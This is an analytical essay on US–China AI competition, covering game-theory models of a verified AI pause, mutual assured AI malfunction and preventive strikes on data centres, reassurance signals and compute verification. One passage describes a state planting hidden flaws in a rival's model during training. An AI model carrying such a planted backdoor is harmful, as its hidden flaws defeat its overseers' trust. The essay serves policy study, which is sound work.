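If inspectors make m findings a month on average, the chance that they miss a secret programme for a whole response window of w months is e<sup>−mw</sup>. If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 as well. Cheating does not pay as long as

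3.2e<sup>−mw</sup> + 1.0(1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>) ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2e<sup>−mw</sup> ≤ 1.5. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

The 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat by comparing the gain from cheating successfully (2.2) with the gain from pausing (1.5), both relative to racing. The monitoring rate must be at least this temptation divided by the response window, so halving the window doubles the minimum rate.

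With a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Inspectors would then catch only 32 percent of cheaters in time. This is enough to deter cheating because a country gains 0.7 over keeping the pause if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it gets caught. In the worked example from Debs and Monteiro's model, B had to detect 75 percent of buildups because A lost only its small investment when B caught it.

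But if a country cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government might cheat because it valued control more than Gan assumes or thought it could fool the inspectors. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in this example.

Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. By month 24, the necessary monitoring would cost each country 1.8 and leave it with 0.7, so both would rather race.

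The end date depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The results are Gan's, except the one for a nine-month doubling time, which comes from solving Gan's equations with that figure.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12 months | 31.8 |
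| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12 months | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | 12 months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 12 months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every nine months | 12 months | About 27 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 12 months | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's, not 13 percent | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
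| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months | Never starts |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, which is longer than any entry in the table, but it would start when AI is more advanced than in Gan's example.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan's analysis is one economist's working paper, and many of its inputs are assumptions. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control. The 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calculated the 81 percent figure for diffusion from it rather than measuring it. Better data would change the dates, but in Gan's model the window shrinks whatever the payoffs, as long as the follower does some research of its own.

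Chips probably accumulate more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If the world's total grew at that rate, the pause in the example could last until about month 27.

Gan's follower may also be too weak to represent China. Its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be if the leader had 1.7 percent of its computing power, but IFP thinks China has about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. If Chinese researchers used their computing power as well as American researchers use theirs, their own research would run at about 32 percent of the American pace. That is faster than in the table's 27 percent case, in which the pause already fails after eight months.

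The danger of a race also affects whether an agreement to pause holds. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which is much riskier than Gan's example, a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement fails at month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

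The model also leaves out false alarms, and it includes the resources that inspections use but not the secrets they expose. Coe and Vaynman think this exposure is the usual obstacle to arms control. Even with enough monitoring, both countries might still race, because each does best by racing if it expects the other to race.

### Would a short lead be decisive?

In Gan's game, a follower that passes the paused leader wins the prize. But this doesn't follow from the model of technical progress. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a 36-month pause, the follower pulls ahead. The leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. So the follower benefits from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage.

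Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects the arguments for and against such a decisive advantage. Once AI does AI research, a small lead could grow quickly. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the distance from the Automated Coder to an AI that beats top experts takes 15 months, and the second half takes three. A six-month lead is about 6 percent of that distance at the start. If the follower stays six months behind, it has covered less than a third of the distance when the leader finishes.

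Delaney describes how the leader could use such a gap to interfere with its rival's AI projects, then build up its economy, industry and finally armed forces, perhaps with entirely new weapons. The Zero Energy result makes the interference more plausible, since breaking into a rival's computers requires no new factories.

The acceleration may not happen. IFP notes that if computing power is the bottleneck or new ideas become harder to find, fully automated research might only maintain the current rate of progress. Anthropic's own tests suggest that progress has sped up with its recent models, but Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no speedup as of August 2026. In the AI Futures Project's slower forecasts, the same progress takes many years, so a six-month lead would matter little.

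Delaney points out that the leader might also never get far ahead if its rival can keep stealing its models. But a rival with few chips would run fewer copies of a stolen model, so it could still fall behind in research and other work the AI does.

Much of what a country would need for military dominance takes years to make. Even if an AI could design a missile interceptor in a day, someone would still have to test it, build a factory and train crews. Advanced AI and robots would shorten this work, perhaps by a lot, but they would need chips and electricity that the country may not have. The delay would give a rival time to respond, even if it had fallen too far behind in software to catch up.

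Nuclear weapons are the strongest obstacle to a quick victory. Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's whole arsenal before the rival noticed. A state can keep its launch systems off outside networks, and swarms of tiny drones attacking its missiles might still leave dozens of warheads intact. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe or building its own bomb. The American lead was not decisive, partly because the United States still had only about 50 bombs in 1948.

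These objections are weakest for cyberattacks, where a lead of months could let one side cripple the other's AI projects, and much stronger against the idea that a country could disarm a nuclear power within months of building a superior AI. But a rival's leaders might expect the worst anyway. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. A government that believed this would want to act before AI took over AI research, even if the weapons it feared were still years away.

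## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that states will deter one another from trying to dominate AI, because a state that tries to get superintelligence for itself can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

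Sabotage could mean secretly tampering with a training run or openly bombing a data centre. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat should keep the peace if A expects B to find the project and stop it. For that to happen, four conditions have to hold:

1. B sees the project before A completes it.
2. B can recognise the point at which the project becomes dangerous.
3. B still has time to decide and act.
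4. B's attack stops the project or delays it long enough to matter.

If each of the four conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all four would hold only 41 percent of the time. In the worked example of hidden arming, B had to stop 75 percent of buildups to deter A. For all four conditions to hold that often, each would need about a 93 percent chance.

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, roughly estimates the odds that this argument holds with China as the saboteur. The estimate combines the 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The same figures imply a 17 percent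 chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgements, and the odds depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

A government that wants to race can't easily dismiss the danger of attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the usual case for racing assumes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival that wants to survive has a strong motive to attack before the race is over.

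### Recognising the danger point

Three RAND researchers were among the first to criticise the idea, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that it could easily mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance.

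This objection fits what outsiders can see of an AI buildup. B would probably notice A's largest data centres long before A finished them, so the first condition mostly holds. But the second condition depends on what the software inside can do, which B can hardly see.

A could also avoid giving B an obvious reason to act. Delaney describes how the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to provoke an attack individually. It might also be hard to tell when A had crossed the red line some people have proposed, AI that improves itself, because AI systems already do part of AI research and could take over the rest gradually.

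Defenders of MAIM reply that a vague threat can still deter. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what a jet would have to do before NATO shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never shoot. A state can also reveal its limits by escalating gradually, starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate before doing anything worse.

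Gradual escalation takes time, though. If B escalated in three stages and needed two months at each to act, wait and talk, it would need six months. That might be possible if AI research speeds up over a year or more, but with only three months of warning B would have to skip the milder steps. Secret sabotage also can't send A a message unless A notices it. Meta's training run for Llama 3 stopped unexpectedly hundreds of times without any sabotage, so A might blame faulty equipment for the damage B caused. If B claimed responsibility, A would get the message, but B would lose the protection of secrecy.

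*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. If they play only once, each country's best choice is sabotage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Whatever the other does, each country does better by choosing sabotage, although both would prefer a truce to mutual sabotage.

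If two states play the game repeatedly and would never restore a broken truce, each has reason to keep the truce as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. A truce depends on both sides expecting to need it later, so a state that expects someone to win the AI race within months has less reason to hold back. Warning time therefore affects even this minor kind of conflict.

Mazarr thinks the danger point may never come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, years earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that the military advantages of being first are easy to overstate, because armed forces adapt to what their enemies do.

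If they are right, B has less reason to attack. But gradual change can still be fast, because advances that each look minor could add up to a large shift within a year. Mazarr accepts that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the reality, and that leaders who expect a sudden advantage might still try to damage a rival's AI industry.

In the RAND collection edited with Perry World House, Kreps worries more about a long approach to advanced AI than a short one, because rivals would spend years guessing at each other's abilities. On this view, reaching advanced AI sooner could make relations more stable. This would happen only if its arrival made each side's strength clear. If a model and its abilities stayed secret, rivals would still be guessing and would have had less time to prepare.

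### Whether an attack would work

The possible attacks range from nearly routine to catastrophic. The mildest on Delaney's list are cyberattacks on data centres and unattributed sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut cables. Assassinating leading researchers and firing missiles at data centres and power lines are more severe. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of a continent.

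Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But many AI chips sit in a few very large data centres, so an attacker might not need to hit every site. Delaney says hardening and scattering the sites would take the leader time and money, which could itself let the follower catch up.

The delay caused by a successful attack depends partly on the victim's supply of new chips. If a country's computing power doubles every nine months and an attack destroys 90 percent of it, the country regains its former computing power in about eight months, provided that deliveries continue as planned and it has somewhere to install the chips. It reaches four times that amount two and a half months later than it would have without the attack. Destroying buildings and power lines would prolong the delay, but a lasting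 delay would probably require repeated attacks or a loss of chip supplies. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of many of these chips, more likely to turn into war.

An attacker may be able to do more damage by making the victim distrust its own AI. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military planning. A false claim would take almost no effort, although the Americans would presumably learn to ignore such claims if they kept finding no flaws.

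Someone who wants sabotage to remain possible should want data centres that are easy to attack. Delaney lists policies that follow from this view, including building the sites far from towns and military bases, so that an attack kills fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside. These policies give a rival more warning and a better chance of a successful attack. But weak security also makes it easier to steal a model, and few governments would leave a vital industry exposed to reassure a rival. Someone who wants the United States to win a race should instead favour hardened sites and training spread over many places.

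Even a well-informed rival could act too late. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack. B would then have to attack before A's AI became good enough to defend the project, which could be well before A had any new weapon.

### Would leaders risk a nuclear war?

Delaney and Rendall et al. stress that the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct war against each other, and an attack on American or Chinese soil could start one.

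A rough calculation shows what leaders would have to believe. Suppose B's leaders consider nuclear war and complete subjugation equally bad, and ignore smaller costs. If they do nothing, they think there is a chance q that A's AI will let A subjugate them. An attack would prevent this with probability s and would lead to nuclear war with probability r. They gain by attacking only if

q × s > r

The numbers below are invented, but they show how belief and warning time could pull in opposite directions as A's project advances.

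| Stage of A's project | Believed chance of subjugation (q) | Chance that an attack prevents it (s) | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: the danger sounds like science fiction | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Middle: the danger is plausible and A's sites are exposed | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Late: the danger is obvious, but A's AI helps defend it | 90% | 10% | 9% |

In this example, B is most willing to attack in the middle stage, because its leaders don't believe in the danger early on and can do little about it later.

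Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war may be less likely because politicians have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it. But the same complacency may lead politicians to neglect the danger of AI that escapes human control. It is also hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, though the United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

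Better information could therefore make a preventive attack more likely. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, who can either explain how powerful AI might become or mostly keep quiet and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark draws this from a RAND study, which found that the odds of a preventive attack depend on what leaders believe about AI. Keeping quiet would be risky, because leaders who learned of the danger late would have less time to negotiate.

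Leaders are already paying attention to AI. The American and Chinese presidents discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could see American data centres clearly and still be surprised by the AI developed there.

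Simulations give a little evidence about how people behave under this pressure. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and other actors in an AI race. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Players don't answer to voters or live through the war they start, and the rules assume that AI will become very powerful. The game therefore shows that people who accept that premise sometimes attack, but not how many real leaders would accept it.

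### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

The most direct study of this question is a RAND report, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, would tempt states to fight. They consider how AGI's arrival would affect politics, setting aside whether it will come soon. They identify variables that make preventive war more or less likely, then apply them to AGI and to three scenarios in which the pressure to attack could lead to war.

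They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a preventive war is more likely if one state already has a monopoly on AGI and wants to keep it than if a state is trying to stop a rival from getting one. In a war to keep a monopoly, the leader attacks the follower, whereas most of the debate about sabotage concerns attacks by a follower on a leader.

The theory of preventive war suggests one reason a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more willing to attack than a state without AGI. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war while neither side has AGI, and would have only a 10 percent chance if its rival alone had it. A state with a monopoly might have a 90 percent chance now and a 50 percent chance once its rival catches up. Either state would lose 0.4 of the value of whatever they are fighting over if its rival succeeded. But the state without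 AGI has to guess whether its rival's project will succeed. If it thinks the chance is even, its expected loss is only 0.2. The state with the monopoly knows that AGI can work because it has built it, so its expected loss stays at 0.4. If the damage from war would equal 0.3 of the same value for either state, only the state with the monopoly gains by attacking.

AGI might also make the war less damaging for the state that has it, for instance by helping it break into the other side's networks. The leader would know from experience what a project looks like at each stage, so it might recognise when a rival's project becomes dangerous, where a follower would not. But the follower's project might be harder to find, because it could need fewer chips once better algorithms had spread or the follower's spies had stolen a model.

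The closest historical precedent supports the low overall estimate. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its early monopoly on the atomic bomb, although the Soviets could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A state with an AGI monopoly today would probably face a rival that could. But one case proves little, and American leaders overestimated how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb.

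### Planning for strikes

In August 2026 the think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the third phase is the most dangerous. Stokes also considers preventive strikes before China has AGI, which would fall in the first two phases.

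Stokes describes diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures the United States could take if China made a surprise breakthrough, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. He calls such strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war (quoted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*). The proposal drew headlines such as *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), but none of his report's nine main recommendations is a plan for strikes. The recommendations include an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and a better way to track what goes into AGI and how well leading systems perform.

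A state would have to track its rival's programme first, because otherwise it would not know when to strike or what to hit. The report concedes that the four phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. At an event to present the report, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify action. He also acknowledged that it had been decades since American intelligence organised itself to obtain technical secrets by spying.

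Both remarks appear in a hostile article on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls an American think tank's proposal to strike Chinese data centres extremely reckless. It quotes the arms analyst William Hartung, who argues that how China may or may not use data centres in future does not justify bombing them. The article grants that a think tank does not speak for the American government, but says that publishing such ideas poisons the atmosphere. Preparing to strike could also leave the United States with less warning, because Chinese officials would have a reason to hide or harden their data centres if they took the preparations seriously.

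In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This shows that a government will treat commercial data centres as military targets, but it is weak evidence about preventive war, because the two countries were already fighting and Iran was not trying to stop a rival from completing an AI project.

RAND researchers have proposed that states prepare to withstand attacks instead of threatening to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In Mazarr's version, the United States would also hide and disperse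 parts of its AI industry, gather better intelligence on China's progress, and exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's AI projects. He doubts that these promises would be enough by themselves, because the two countries trust each other so little.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither gained by going first. MAIM would instead depend on both sides remaining vulnerable to a first strike. Resilience lowers s, the chance that an attack works, which makes attacking less tempting.

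But Debs and Monteiro's model shows that if resilience prevents B from stopping A's programme by attacking, B can't deter A from going ahead and has to live with whatever A builds. That may be tolerable if advances are gradual and B can develop defences in time. If the first superintelligence could overwhelm any defence, B would have given up its best chance to stop it. Dispersing and hiding chips also makes a buildup less visible, which could revive the fear of secret projects that the policy is meant to reduce.

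### Can the leading state reassure its rivals?

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if it easily could. The United States would offer this reassurance for its own benefit, since a war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

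This is the commitment problem again, and powerful AI makes it worse in two ways. An American promise has to hold after the United States has become much stronger and cares less about what others can do to it. The promise also has to survive changes in the country's leaders and in what they want. China might believe an American president's assurances and still worry about the next president, or about how the current one would behave with so much power.

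Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, meaning an action that is supposed to show good intentions because it costs something.

| When the state pays | Example | Why a state that plans to trample might still do it |
|---|---|---|
| Now, whatever it does later | Spending heavily on AI that reliably follows rules | It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a peaceful state does |
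| Later, whatever it does | Keeping up that spending for years | The cost doesn't change what it gains by trampling |
| Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies expect it to keep | Dominance may be worth more than its reputation |
| Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving valuable assets with a third party | The assets may be worth less than dominance |

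Suppose dominance would be worth 10 to an aggressive government. Giving up 3 now to look peaceful would still leave it with a gain of 7, so it would do that and dominate its rivals later. A penalty of 12 for breaking its promise of peace would deter it, but that penalty would be far too small if AI later made dominance worth 100. A signal that China would believe today may therefore fail when China needs to rely on it.

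Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. Together, these imply a 12.5 percent chance of disaster. If American signals halve the last of these probabilities, the total falls to about 6 percent, which would be enough to prevent an attack if China would attack only above 10 percent. But if China were already certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the same signals would lower the danger only from 50 to 25 percent. Reassurance works best early, while leaders still have doubts, and it may need to last only until China expects to catch up.

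Some of the proposed measures are fairly modest. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their systems to behave. The government could require a public process for changing those rules. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, though the wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-enabled weapons might not meet either condition. Some signals could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret AI-derived weapons, China might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

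More ambitiously, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept this arrangement today. They also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, an idea they trace to the engineer Eric Drexler. This would require a reliable way to determine who had attacked first.

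Whether China would believe any of this depends partly on how the United States has behaved. Patell and Guest expect a reputation for restraint to make promises more credible. Five days after the date on their paper, the United States and Israel attacked Iran during negotiations, partly to bring down its government. Other rivals of the United States may well trust American assurances less as a result.

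American officials would also have to answer for companies they don't run. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. China might see a private laboratory's breakthrough the same way, whatever the White House had promised.

The strongest reassurance would be to make trampling impossible, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably, and every later system it helped to build would have to refuse too. China would also need to know that the United States had no other powerful AI in a secret data centre. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. An American government seems unlikely to allow that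 without similar access to China's computing power.

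## Can an inspected agreement give enough warning?

A promise is easier to believe if the other side can check it. American officials argued for years about how good the checking had to be. In 1988 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, told the Senate that verification is effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. His successors kept this standard, under which small violations may go undetected.

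### How nuclear agreements met that standard

The IAEA's inspectors work to a numerical version of this standard. They have a deadline for noticing that a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, is missing. The deadline depends on how long the state would need to turn that material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it for a bomb | Goal for detecting a loss |
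|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

For the most dangerous materials, a state could finish a bomb before the deadline for detection, so the IAEA relies partly on the fear of getting caught. Measurement error also makes detection harder. A large plant can separate eight tonnes of plutonium from used fuel in a year. If inspectors can measure that flow only to within 1 percent, enough plutonium for ten bombs (80 kg) could go missing without standing out in the accounts, so they also use cameras and seals.

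In 1992 the IAEA's measurements showed that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium. But before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and missed a large weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to the ones they checked. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 reform, gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, could tolerate slower detection. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. A hundred hidden warheads would have added less than 2 percent to that total and left the other side's submarines as safe as before. A violation large enough to change the balance would have taken years to build. Both sides met the treaty's limits by the end of 2001. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under its successor, New START.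 Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The US government said that without inspectors it could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2023.

Negotiators can also slow the buildup itself. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at about a year for at least a decade. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 standard units of enrichment work. The agreement limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, each doing a little less than one unit a year. Before the agreement, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and a larger stock of partly enriched uranium, so its breakout time was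 two or three months.

The extra months mattered because diplomacy is slow. Inspectors could have to wait 24 days to enter a suspicious site. A formal dispute could take another 35 days, and restoring United Nations sanctions 30 more. Those 89 days would have left about nine months of a one-year breakout time, but would have used up all of the earlier breakout time of two or three months.

The IAEA reported that Iran kept within the agreement's main limits until after the United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and by early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days. That is the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and it doesn't count building the bomb or account for any secret enrichment plant. New START and the Iran agreement both broke down in public, so an agreement needs to leave enough time to respond to a party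 that withdraws as well as to one that cheats.

### What inspectors would check

AI has no agreed threshold like the eight kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear inspections, but inspectors could count the hardware that supplies its computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI requires it.

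Suppose A declares a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and hands over records of what it has trained there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides B's job into four parts. B has to confirm that A's models came from the training A described, that the models pass any tests the agreement requires, that the declared work accounts for all the computing the data centre could have done, and that A has no large collection of chips elsewhere.

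For the first part, inspectors can repeat randomly chosen pieces of a training run and see whether they get the recorded result. If A has faked 10 percent of the record, repeating 30 pieces gives a 96 percent chance of repeating at least one faked piece. If A has faked only 1 percent, the chance is 26 percent.

For the third part, inspectors compare the declared work with the site's power use and number of chips. As at the plutonium plant, a small percentage error in a large total could hide a lot. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed perform about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the inspectors' total could be off by 5 percent, A could hide 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

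Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough to verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips keep trustworthy logs of their work | B must trust the chip's maker, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
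| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work adds up to the site's total | Inspectors need trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | A may choose loyal staff |
| Interviews | Expose inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy on sites and communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

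If each of the six layers had an independent 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But a flaw in the hardware could defeat the first three at once, and a loyal workforce could defeat the last three. If the layers in each group always failed together, but the two groups failed independently, the chance of missing the violation would be 25 percent.

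Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on a list of unsolved problems. The methods are also meant for jobs that run on thousands of chips for several months, so they would not reliably catch a short job on a small cluster.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar judgement about timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, but could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres. They expect that states could verify such rules after five years of serious effort, but that verification of AI-enabled weapons would still be limited. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including fast progress in algorithms,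 training spread over many small sites and military work on the same chips.

Inspectors who can see everything on a chip can also steal the model. Coe and Vaynman blame this trade-off between transparency and security for the rarity of arms control. Harack and colleagues propose a small data centre that both countries have inspected and both trust. A's encrypted records would go in, and only the result of the check would come out. If this worked, it would largely remove the trade-off, so the data centre could matter more than any sensor. Both sides would have to believe that nobody had tampered with it.

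### A halt and a slower climb

Two proposals would use these tools in very different ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop AI from becoming more capable for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, possibly decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI keep improving under a limit that the United States and China raise together.

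| | The halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and requires approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> | Allows larger runs in licensed data centres, up to a shared capability limit |
| Chips | Governments find existing chips, concentrate and monitor them, and track new ones | The same, and the stock keeps growing |
| Research on algorithms | Bans research that leads towards superintelligence | Companies must publish it, but need permission to use dangerous results |
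| End point | When superintelligence can be built safely | In the scenario, about 2040 |

A violation of the halt is easy to define, but it could happen quickly, since 10,000 hidden H100s would pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a day and a half. Passing the limit would do little harm by itself. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that models slightly above it, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, were already available to the public.

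A better test is how long a cheater would need to train a model as good as today's best. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, many of them far less. That includes models that advanced the state of the art. The same hidden chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under five months. A cheater would also need Anthropic's methods and computing power for failed experiments, and would then have to go well beyond today's models to build superintelligence. Still, five months is a short time for inspectors to find a site, convince their governments and organise a response.

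The limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research as well, but inspectors can't count ideas, so they would have to depend on interviews and whistleblowers. These are the cheapest methods on Baker and colleagues' list and among the hardest to rely on.

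By its own estimates, Plan A gives longer warning of a hidden project. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, says that inspectors could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The project would fall behind because its stock of chips would stay small while the legal stock grew. If this is right, inspectors could have years to find it. But the ten-year figure depends on how much a hidden team gains from published algorithms.

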